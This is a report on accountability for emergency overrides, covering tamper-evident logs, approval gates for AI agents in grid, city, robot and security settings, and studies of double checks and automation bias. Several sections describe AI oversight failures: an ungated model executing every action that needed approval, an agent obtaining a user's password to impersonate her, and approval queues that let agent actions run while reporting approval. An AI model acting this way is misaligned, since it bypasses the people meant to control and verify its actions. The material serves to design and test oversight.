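In the Northfield record, the supervisor approved the suspension at 18:43:05, and it began a second later. If his computer's clock had been five seconds fast, the record would have shown his approval at 18:43:10, four seconds after the suspension began. An investigator might then have concluded that the operator acted without approval and that the supervisor approved the suspension afterwards to protect her.

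Hashes can show which entry came first without a clock. If the entry for the suspension contains the hash of the approval, the approval must have existed first, because nobody could have guessed its hash. Schneier and Kelsey propose linking logs on different machines this way. One machine sends its current chain value to another, which stores it in its own log. This also makes either log harder to rewrite, since an intruder would have to change both.

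But the order of log entries does not show how much time passed between them. Checking whether the operator exceeded her 15 minutes requires a clock, and someone who can turn that clock back can extend the permission. The controller should measure the permission with a timer that runs independently of the displayed time. It should also log every clock adjustment, with the time before and after, so that investigators can correct the earlier entries.

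During an outage, the controller has to keep its own log and send it later. Because the keys evolve, an intruder who arrives during the outage can't alter earlier entries undetected. Schneier and Kelsey describe one version in which couriers carry diskettes containing the messages that start a log, and another in which people read about 22 digits over the telephone. An engineer cut off by a flood could similarly read a shortened form of the latest chain value to a dispatcher in another town, who would write it down with the time. Nobody could then rewrite the earlier entries without creating a mismatch.

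The organisation also has to decide what happens if the controller can't write to its log. A full disk shouldn't prevent an emergency stop. For a command that loosens a limit, a short-lived permission and a paper record signed by two people would be a reasonable substitute for the usual log entry. When someone copies the paper record into the log, the entry should give both the time of the action and the time of the copying, so that nobody mistakes it for an automatic record.

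### A formal definition of accountability

A complete and accurate record is of little use if breaking the rules has no consequences. Under the working definition in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011), an entity is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, "with some non-zero probability it is, or could be, punished". Punishment means that the violator ends up worse off, on average or in the typical case, than if it had complied, not counting bad luck unrelated to the violation.

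To apply this to an override, take a policy that forbids chlorine limits above 3 milligrams. An engineer sets the limit to 4 because it spares her an hour of extra sampling. Let g be what she gains, p the probability that a reviewer discovers the violation, and s the cost of the sanction to her. On average, she is worse off if:

p × s > g

If reviewers examine one override in ten and always recognise a violation, the sanction must be more than ten times as large as the engineer's gain to deter her. A waterworks could impose sanctions that severe, but they may also discourage engineers who have a good reason to act. When overrides are rare, reviewing all of them seems better, because certain detection allows milder sanctions.

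The working definition is weak for shared accounts. Suppose seven people know the password and the manager punishes one of them at random whenever someone violates the policy. The violator faces a one-in-seven risk of punishment that she would otherwise have avoided, so she may count as accountable under the definition. But six times out of seven, the manager punishes an innocent colleague. A workable rule for control rooms also has to protect people from false blame.

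*Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) focuses on identifying who caused a violation. In its model, a group caused a violation if its members broke the rules, the violation would still have happened if everyone else had followed the rules, and no smaller group would have been enough. In the paper's worked example, which resembles dual control, one party can sign ordinary requests alone but needs a second party's signature for special ones. Trusted software carries out the requests and records who signed. The paper compares this with a hospital where a doctor may open the file of a colleague's patient in an emergency and justify it later.

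Applied to the waterworks, the model gives these verdicts:

- If the engineer signs a forbidden command by herself, she alone is responsible.
- If a colleague gives her his signing key and she uses it to forge his approval, they are jointly responsible, because either could have prevented the violation by following the rules.
- If the colleague gives his key to an outsider who never uses it, and the engineer signs the forbidden command by herself, only she is responsible. The colleague was reckless, but his recklessness had no effect.

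The log does not always contain enough evidence to determine who is at fault. In another of their examples, one party sends a value to another, and each then reports a different value to the trusted software. Either may be lying. The same problem would arise if a shift supervisor asked for a limit of 3 by telephone and the engineer entered 4. Unless someone recorded the call, an investigator would have only two conflicting accounts.

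A more general obstacle is private communication. If the supervisor tells the engineer in the corridor to break the rule, the log looks the same as if she had decided alone. Künnemann and colleagues show that full accountability is impossible for practically any system in which people can talk unobserved. They avoid the problem by accepting the simplest explanation that fits the record, which includes the engineer, who did break the rule, but not the supervisor. This is mathematically convenient but unfair to subordinates, so an operator who acts on an order should be able to enter it as the reason, and the system should prompt the superior to confirm it.

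They also distinguish accountability in this sense from blame in law, which requires intent and foreseeability as well, so their verdicts do not settle who is to blame. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) had earlier shown in *Accountability* that verifiability, the ability to check that a system worked correctly, is a restricted form of accountability. A utility's logs can therefore be good enough to establish that someone broke a rule but not who did.

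### Telling a person from an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, often with permissions a person gives it. If the engineer lets an agent adjust the pumps under her account, the log records its commands under her name. An investigator then can't tell from the log whether she gave a command, approved the agent's proposal or was away. NIST regards this as a common problem, because people share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts for convenience.

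*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has the necessary permissions. The user creates a digital authorisation for the agent, much as people let a calendar application read their appointments. For the pumps, the authorisation might name the engineer, the agent, two pumps and a maximum speed.

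Agents can pass tasks to other agents, so permissions may extend further than the user expected. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic credentials that prevent each further delegation from expanding the original permission. They don't guarantee that the original permission was sensible, and a model may have chosen it. *Provable Authority* (2026) suggests checking agents against the same record of authority that an organisation uses for its human delegates. Before each transaction, the software checks the remaining limits and issues a single-use credential. This would make it easier for an auditor to compare what the engineer and her agent were each allowed to do.

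American standards for linking agents' actions to people are at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, and logs to link each action to the agent that performed it. They also ask the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's action to a human authorisation so that nobody can deny it. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk announcement, that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, says in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence") that it has released a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments. The project initially covers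 agents inside organisations and excludes unknown agents from outside.

These proposals work best for agents that identify themselves. An agent with the engineer's password can simply sign in as her, and a missing agent label doesn't show that a human acted. For an emergency override, the system should therefore require positive evidence of a person, such as a PIN on a separate keypad or a touch on a hardware key that no software can operate. The log entry should then state which of these happened:

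- The engineer gave the command herself.
- The agent proposed this command, and she approved it.
- The agent acted under a general authorisation that she had given earlier.

In the last two cases, the entry also needs the agent's identity and software version, the limits of its authorisation, and what the engineer saw when she approved. Approval is weak evidence of judgement if an agent asks for it forty times a shift. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, which undermines the accountability approval was meant to provide. An agent may also ask its user for a password as part of a task and then impersonate her. An operator should never be able to give an agent her override credential in response to such a request.

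### Naming operators without exposing them

A log that identifies every operator also shows when each one works, how quickly they respond and how often they override the AI. An employer could use it to rank staff or to build a case against someone it already wants to dismiss. Operators who expect this may hesitate to intervene, or may look for ways around the log. But if the log were anonymous, they would find it harder to show that a colleague's mistake wasn't theirs.

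A system can sometimes hold people accountable without identifying them. Feigenbaum and colleagues include in their account of accountability systems in which participants stay anonymous, and others that reveal an identity only after a violation. If an override exceeds its time limit, for example, the software could suspend the emergency permission on the operator's card without telling anyone whose card it was. That is enough to enforce a simple limit, but after an accident investigators need to interview the operator, so someone must be able to find out who it was.

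A practical compromise is to give each operator a pseudonym, such as "operator 17", and keep the list of names separately. The routine reviewer then judges an override without knowing who made it, which also reduces favouritism. Two people from different departments, perhaps one of them a staff representative, would have to agree that a case justifies revealing the name, and the log would record their agreement. But pseudonyms protect people poorly in small teams. At a plant with only three engineers, anyone with the duty roster can guess who acted at three in the morning.

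Encryption can limit access further. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the trusted server gives partly trusted readers keys to only certain types of entry. The chain values cover the encrypted text, so these readers can still check the whole log for tampering. If the utility stores names and actions as separate entry types, a researcher studying overrides could receive the actions without the names.

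Data protection rules may require an employer to erase a name eventually, but removing it from an entry in a tamper-evident log would change the entry's hash and look like tampering. Storing only a hash of the name doesn't solve this, because anyone with a staff list can hash every name on it and find the match. The software should hash the name together with a long random number and put only the result in the log. It keeps the name and the number in a separate file, where an authorised investigator can use them to verify who acted. When the retention period ends, the utility deletes both, and the log still passes its integrity checks.

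## Prototypes and simulations for AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers published designs that make an AI system wait for a person's approval or let a person take over from it. Some ran their software and counted what it blocked, while others described an architecture and deferred testing. The tests with published figures used simulated grids, buildings and robots, and no human operator took part.

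### An approval that works only once

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant for the control room of a transmission grid. The operator types a question, and a language model selects one of nine tools and fills in its settings. The tools work on a digital twin, here a computer model of the Greek transmission network that uses historical measurements, and cannot switch real equipment. Six run without approval. The operator has to approve each use of the other three, which simulate the loss of power lines or start a forecast.

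When the model proposes one of these three tools, the software suspends the request and creates an approval token, a code for that one request. The operator has to confirm the request in a separate prompt on the dashboard; typing "yes" into the conversation doesn't count. The token is valid only for the same user, session, tool and arguments (the settings, such as which line to simulate), and by default it expires after five minutes.

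Suppose an operator approves a simulation of losing line 12:

- If anyone presents the same token again, the software refuses it. It marks a token as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed.
- If "line 12" becomes "line 21", the request no longer matches the arguments that the operator approved and needs a new approval.
- A request from another user or another session doesn't match either.
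- After five minutes, the token is worthless and the operator needs a new one.

The software refused already-used tokens in every repetition of the test, and it refused expired tokens with lifetimes of one and five minutes. In all 75 runs of the main test that involved approval, every action that ran had the approved arguments. But none of the reported attacks changed the arguments between approval and execution, so only the design, not the test results, supports the claim that the software protects against altered requests.

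Such a token gives an approval a very narrow scope, and it would suit commands to real equipment with two additions. The first is approval by a second person for dual control, because the operator who makes the request also approves it, and the token is only a check on the AI. The second is a check, just before a switching command is executed, that the conditions the operator saw still hold. The token doesn't depend on the state of the grid, which can change a lot in five minutes. The Northfield controller announced its load shedding only two minutes ahead.

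### What the control room tests found

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including ordinary questions, requests with missing data, failed services and attempts to manipulate the model. A program simulated the operator and approved the model's proposals. The main model attempted all the tasks five times, for a total of 590 runs. It chose the right tools in 96.5% of the runs where this applied and completed 93.7% of all tasks.

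In every run, the assistant used only tools on the list, stayed within five steps, carried out no gated action without approval, and took every figure in its results from the underlying calculations. These four rules also held in a separate test with four language models and 1,416 runs, although the models differed in how many tasks they completed.

Without the protective software, the same model carried out the gated action in all 45 runs that should have required approval, and only 39.2% of its answers contained properly supported numbers. Switching off only the approval gate also let all 45 actions through. The gate, rather than the model's own caution, was therefore preventing these actions. The result is weaker evidence of protection against a determined attacker, because the researchers assumed that nobody could tamper with the gate.

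A perfect score also does not rule out failures. If a rule holds in all of n independent runs, the lowest true success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n), which is 99.8% for 1,416 runs. Only 180 of those runs involved approval, and their bound is 98.35%, which would still allow about one unapproved action in 60. These 180 runs repeated the same 15 tasks, so they are weaker evidence about live operation than 180 unrelated requests would be.

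The gate also cannot detect when a proposal differs from the operator's request. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, the operator's request named two power lines but the model's proposal contained only one. The approval rule held, since the software ran only the approved proposal, but the result would not have answered the operator's question. A simulation that leaves out a failed line may make the grid look safer than it is. An attentive operator could notice the missing line in the prompt, but the program playing the operator could not.

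The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with nearly two seconds for the language model, so an organisation has little reason to omit them for speed. These figures exclude the time a person needs to read and decide.

### Pausing a city's algorithms

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* covers longer interventions and gives some power to people outside the control room. The duty engineer may order a four-hour pause only when there is an immediate risk to safety. A designated municipal controller may pause an algorithm for up to 72 hours if measurements of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross an agreed limit. A civic board with community representatives may impose a hold of up to 30 days when the harm is serious, persistent or systemic, and must then require a plan to reduce the harm. Any resident may request an override, but only the controller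 or the board can grant the two longer ones.

The evidence must be a measurement beyond its limit, but a duty engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. The suggested limits include 30 minutes of lost accessibility within 24 hours and a disparity ratio of 1.2, which compares a protected group's loss, relative to its normal use, with everyone else's. City staff and organisations for tenants, older people and disabled people helped choose what to measure but did not endorse the limits.

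An override may only switch the system to a fallback that engineers have already validated. For electricity, the fallback removes machine learning from dispatch, rotates the power cuts and exempts clinics and lifts. This is better than the Northfield operator's only option, which was to suspend automatic shedding at the substation, because the fallback would have kept protecting the line under simpler rules.

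The study simulated three cases with synthetic data. The grid case covered one day with a power shortage, in 15-minute steps. In the building case, older people stayed in a community centre until 22:00, although the heating went down at 20:00. The traffic case had 16 junctions and one bus corridor, and its fallback gave pedestrians a green phase in every cycle and gave buses priority.

| Simulation | Measure | Normal controller | With override |
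|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Energy withheld from protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Grid | Energy withheld from other customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Grid | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Building | Hours of discomfort for older visitors | 2 | 0 |
| Building | Energy use | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic | Median wait for pedestrians | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Traffic | Mean delay for vehicles | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
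| Traffic | Mean deviation from the bus interval | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The drawbacks look modest, at about 1% more energy in the building and six more seconds per vehicle. In the grid case, the override left the total shortage unchanged but moved most of it to other customers. The improvement depends heavily on the starting point. The normal grid controller minimised an objective that put protected customers at a disadvantage, so a city with a fairer controller would gain less.

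The simulations are also better evidence for the fallbacks than for the rules about who may order them. In the published algorithm, software applies the fallback as soon as a measurement crosses its limit, without waiting for a controller or board to decide. The results therefore can't show whether either would decide well or in time.

The study also offers a proof that if the fallback keeps the disparity ratio below its limit at every step, the ratio for the whole override stays below it too, but this fails when the groups use electricity at different times. Suppose protected customers need 9 MWh in the first hour and 1 in the second, while the others need 1 and then 9. If everyone loses half their electricity in the first hour and none in the second, the ratio in the first hour is 1, meaning both groups lose the same share. Over both hours, protected customers lose 4.5 of their 10 MWh and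 the others lose 0.5 of theirs, so the ratio is 9. A utility that adopts such a limit should therefore also check it over the whole period.

### Which actions need a named approver

Because people approve by reflex when they get too many requests, designers need a rule for picking out the actions that matter.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents at financial firms into three tiers. Reversible steps, such as looking up a suspicious address, need no approval. Medium-impact actions need an analyst's countersignature. Actions that affect customers, bind the firm legally or are hard to reverse need explicit approval from a named person and a recorded justification. In the paper's example, an email that probably impersonates a client requests a transfer of €184,000.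 The agent's confidence is 0.71, so the process stops for an analyst to countersign.

The weak point is that the coordinating AI agent chooses each action's tier. The planned test requires a macro-F1 score of at least 0.9 for these choices. This is the average of three scores, one per tier, each combining the share of the tier's actions that the agent finds with the share of its assignments to that tier that are correct. Suppose there are 100 actions in each tier, and the agent wrongly sends 20 of the most serious to the tier that needs no approval. The scores would be 0.91 for the no-approval tier, 1 for the middle tier and 0.89 for the most serious tier, with an average of 0.93. The system would pass even though a fifth of the most serious actions went ahead without human approval. It would be safer to keep a fixed list of actions that always need a named approver and let the agent move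 other actions only to stricter tiers.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) comes closer to such a list. It adapts the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a self-driving car may drive itself, to AI that defends computer networks. The adapted version specifies which equipment the AI may touch, when it may act, how sensitive the data may be and what kinds of action are allowed. In one example, the AI may isolate test machines by itself but needs two approvals to act on production identities or customer-facing services. If it lacks current information about maintenance work, it may only make suggestions. An operator must be able to halt the AI through at least two independent channels, and the halt must reduce its permissions.

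They also turn human oversight into a number, P, the probability that a qualified person can override an action before a deadline. Organisations would estimate it from records of how fast staff respond, whether the override channels work and who is on call. It then enters a score for how far the organisation that deployed the AI is accountable for an incident:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the permitted domain) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if required safeguards failed)

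If all three weights are 1, P is 0.9 and the safeguards work, an action outside the domain scores 1.1. The weights are a policy choice, so the score is useful mainly as a checklist of what to investigate.

Kang and colleagues apply their method to two invented incidents. In one, the AI mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers need. The audit marks human intervention as passed because a person could have responded in time, even though the service went down. A pass here therefore means only that an override was possible.

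In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, whether a robot needs approval for an action depends on its surroundings. A robot may grasp an object freely in a simulation but need permission when people share the room. The software can also approve a command with less force or speed than requested. In a simulated test, it blocked every medium- or high-risk request that lacked approval, but allowed all such requests when the approval interface was removed. A random number generator supplied the approvals, so the test showed that the software enforces refusals, but not when a person would refuse.

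A wider test of the robot software included 507 unauthorised requests, and 17 of them passed even though every request went through the checks. An approval also can't cover what happens after the robot starts moving. The monitoring software detected 61.3% of violations during operation, but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. These rates are little guide to how real sensors would perform, since the simulation's settings already implied an average of about 60%, but they show why a person needs a way to stop the robot after approving its task.

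*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* proposes a record for industrial computers that would let a reviewer compare an approval with what the equipment then did. The table shows what the other designs record and how far their authors have tested them.

| Design | Main contents of the record | Tested | Only proposed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylonas and colleagues | Arguments, approvals, blocked requests, use of tokens, results | Approval gate, with a program as operator | Study with human operators |
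| *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* | Limit crossed, level of override, fallback, duration, groups affected | Fallbacks in three simulations | Decisions by city staff and a civic board |
| *Harnessing Embodied Agents* | Proposals, rule decisions, sensor data, human interventions, outcomes | Approval gate, with random approvals | Real robots and human supervisors |
| Fatouros and colleagues | Prompts, tool calls, tier and reason for it, human decisions, refusals | Nothing yet | Whole design, with a test plan |
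| Kang and colleagues | Model and policy versions, commands, approvals, override drills, break-glass use | Two scenarios on paper | Whole design |

### Whether the accountable person has control

A record can name an approver who had no real power over the action. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes building an approval queue to hold certain AI agent actions until a person had decided on them. An audit later found that some actions could run without that decision, even while the system reported that approval existed. Jarmak concludes that an approval gate only records assent if it cannot change execution.

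The same work includes a two-pass accountability audit and argues that an organisation should assign responsibility only where control exists. The organisation can test for control by sending a real rejection through the system. If the named person can't stop, revise or narrow the action, the organisation has to give that person the authority before holding them accountable.

A utility could put the Northfield supervisor through such a test, using a harmless command:

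- To find out whether he can stop an action, he rejects the request, and someone checks at the controller that nothing changed.
- To find out whether he can inspect it, he opens the line loads and the list of protected customers from his own desk before the deadline.
- To find out whether he can reverse it, he approves the command and then restores the old setting without help from the supplier or an administrator.

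If an operator fails the last part of the test, he may still be useful for a second opinion, but somebody else who can undo the command has to be on duty. The utility should repeat the test after software updates, since an update can break the link between the approval screen and the controller while both appear to work.

The approval route also has to cover what happens while a request is pending. Jarmak points out that if an agent keeps working, a rejection may arrive after other steps have come to depend on the action. Stopping everything lets one doubtful request block unrelated work. The organisation therefore has to specify what pauses, what the agent may not do until the decision, and when an approval stops being valid. On a power grid, the pause itself may be dangerous, so the controller needs a safe interim setting.

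Jarmak also advises widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that the agent can safely replace passwords. Likewise, the Greek assistant's clean record with forecasts wouldn't justify letting it switch power lines. This advice comes mostly from software development, where a team can often restore an earlier version, and Jarmak found no strong studies supporting the practices on approval gates and accountability. The rejection test is still worth doing because it takes little effort and tests the organisation's own system.

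### Operators under stress

In the Greek tests, a program played the operator. It had no alarms or phone calls to handle, and it couldn't misread a line number, hesitate to contradict a manager or approve a request just to dismiss the prompt. Simulations like this can show that software waits for an approval, but they can't show how good a human operator's approval would be or how long it would take when several things go wrong at once.

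Response times from drills are only a partial substitute for those from real emergencies. Kang and colleagues propose judging human oversight partly by whether 95% of overrides happen within the deadline. But staff in a drill usually expect something to happen, and the slowest 5% may include emergencies that occur when staff are ill and the network is down. An organisation that uses this measure should report real emergencies separately, even if there are only a few.

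Mylonas and colleagues plan a study in which the same operators work with and without the assistant in a simulated control room. They want to measure how quickly operators understand a situation, how many errors they make, whether they trust the assistant to the right degree and whether they notice when it has used the wrong data. The researchers will probably have to plant mistakes, because at the rate of 3 wrong proposals in 60, collecting 60 natural mistakes would take about 1,200 proposals. Planting mistakes at a much higher rate would shorten the study but also make operators more wary. To test an emergency path, the study would also need urgent alarms, a second task that competes for attention and some cases where the approver doesn't answer.

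Some effects develop too slowly to appear in such a session. Jarmak cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people in industrial process control who handle only rare faults lose touch with how the system normally behaves. An operator may therefore pass a test in the first month but do worse after two quiet years in which the AI made nearly all the decisions. Detecting this decline would require testing the same crews repeatedly over that period, with emergencies they had not practised.

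## Experiments on second checkers and on being identified

The rules for emergency actions assume that a second person catches the first person's mistakes, and that people behave better if they know that someone can identify them and review what they did. The tests of approval gates for AI systems involved no human approvers. Experiments that test these assumptions with real people come mostly from hospitals, flight simulators and studies in which volunteers compare photographs of faces. Many of these experiments involved no AI, and none put a trained operator in charge of an AI controller.

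### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested this form of dual control in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks as the nurses treated a simulated adult with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

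The second check worked much better for catching the wrong vial than the wrong dose. According to *Independent Double Checks*, an article by the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, all the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the pairs assigned to single checks. Only 7 of 21 double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 single-check pairs. NursingCenter's *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) describes the advantage on weight-based doses as not statistically significant. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which probably made the difference between the groups look smaller.

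Pfeiffer (2020) helps explain these results by defining a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label. A second nurse can make every comparison correctly without the critical thinking needed to notice that the prescription is wrong for the patient. Similarly, a control-room supervisor can easily confirm that the operator has selected the right substation, but it is harder to judge whether anyone should suspend its protection.

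On real wards, nurses rarely carry out the double check that the rules require. In the opinion piece *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes her team's study of more than 5,100 doses that 298 nurses gave to over 1,500 children. Observers followed the nurses in a Sydney hospital, and a reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared it with the patient's records. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36, or 1%, received one. Another 92.5% received a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

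Where policy required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they carried it out and 71 when they did not. These rates are high because the study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The study found no benefit from primed checks but cannot rule out a moderate one. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to assess their effect.

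Nurses sometimes asked for a second check when the policy made it optional. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for doses that one nurse checked. The nurses may have asked when they were unsure, which would have given the second nurse a specific doubt to resolve. But because they chose when to ask, the comparison doesn't prove that the second check prevented errors.

This hospital's audit trail would have looked excellent, because more than nine in ten of the doses that required two names had them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on compliance, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive.

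Double-checking is harder still in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses mentioned the incorrect step to each other without recognising that it was wrong. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

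The wider evidence on nurses is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors or harm. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, but the researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered to patients. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors and deaths did not increase. This is a reason to doubt routine double checks, although data from a single unit could easily miss a change in very rare, fatal errors, and Westbrook is campaigning to end mandatory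 checks.

Doctors have had more success with a different kind of review. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports on a trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, in which cross-checking between physicians reduced adverse events by 40%. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018) explain in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* that most of the reduction was in near misses. The trial is still good evidence that a second professional can help. Cross-checking may work better because one doctor can question another's treatment, while a nurse who compares a label with an order mainly confirms that they match.

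### What independence between checkers means

Two checkers are independent if the second is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. The probability that both miss it is then the product of their separate probabilities:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses)

ISMP recommends double checks for a few high-risk tasks. It calculates that a second check that catches 95% of errors would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%. But this assumes that the second person catches 95% of the errors the first person let through, which may be the hardest to see. The studies of double checks that ISMP lists report detection rates from 15% to 100%, so 95% is optimistic for planning.

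*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) compared single checks with independent double checks, in which each nurse had to work separately. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines containing planted errors. Each pair used both methods, in random order. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks, which took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

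The table compares these results with what the formula predicts if both nurses in a pair catch the same share of errors when working alone.

| Nurses | Caught with a single check | Predicted for two independent checkers | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

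Experienced nurses' results were close to the prediction. Early-career nurses did no better with a double check than alone, and the apparent decline from 73% to 67% could have been due to chance.

Some of the shortfall would occur even if the nurses never communicated, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and every nurse catches 90% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones. A nurse working alone then catches 66% of all errors. Two nurses both miss 1% of the easy errors and about 34% of the hard ones, so together they catch about 83%, rather than the 88% they would catch if each had a 66% chance of spotting any error. A second approver is likewise least likely to catch the mistakes that nearly everybody overlooks.

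People may also put less effort into a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing. Early-career nurses in the 2026 trial detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They probably relied on the colleague who would check after them. If the second checker also relies on the first, both people named in the record check less carefully than they would alone.

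Priming has a more direct effect. In ISMP's example, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that the syringe contains five units of insulin, so the colleague expects to see five units. Deference causes a similar problem if the second person has doubts but gives way to someone more senior. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

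Checkers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they use the same faulty information. ISMP Canada distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the task or the display. A second person will rarely make the same slip, but a badly printed decimal point is likely to mislead both people. In the Northfield example, the supervisor's screen would have shown the same outdated customer list as the operator's. If the operator had not taken the technicians' call, both would have seen "Priority: ordinary" and let the controller disconnect the hospital.

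An approver therefore needs a separate source of information as well as a separate login. In Northfield, that source could be the latest switching report from the substation. The approval screen should show the request and the relevant measurements first, and the operator's reason only after the approver has made a provisional decision. This takes time, so it suits permanent changes better than a decision due within two minutes. Specific questions also help. In one study on ISMP's list, nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identifiers.

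### Two-person crews and automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automation has not reported it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments on both. Students did simple flying tasks on a computer, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map.

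The first experiment compared 80 students, some with and some without a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. But the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84. An AI controller could likewise reduce total accidents even if its operators overlook more of the dangers it misses.

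The second experiment tested whether another person would help, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the pilot pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students all knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

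On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone on either measure. If two people had each missed an average of 1.85 events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times in six. With 96 crews, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit from working in pairs, and professional pilots might cooperate better than students who had just met. The co-pilot's arithmetic also took up attention, though telephone calls and alarms do the same in a control room.

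Telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce their errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (2000). A general reminder to check thus seems weaker than a prompt to check something specific, like the one about patient identifiers. But even a good prompt can't help with omissions if it appears only when the automation has detected something.

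Skitka also investigated why people follow wrong instructions. In a written exercise, 70 students imagined that an aircraft's computer and its gauges disagreed about which engine had failed. They were told how reliable each source was and made 18 choices. On average, they showed no preference for the computer, and they generally followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than distrusted them. A control panel should therefore display an independent measurement next to the AI system's recommendation. However, the exercise gave exact percentages for each source's reliability, which operators would not have in a real emergency.

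### Pairs and algorithms in face matching

Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, found a clearer benefit from working in pairs. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, which is surprisingly difficult with strangers. In the first experiment, 60 students took a standard test alone, individually with an experimenter present, or in pairs that discussed each decision. The pairs were more accurate than both groups of individuals.

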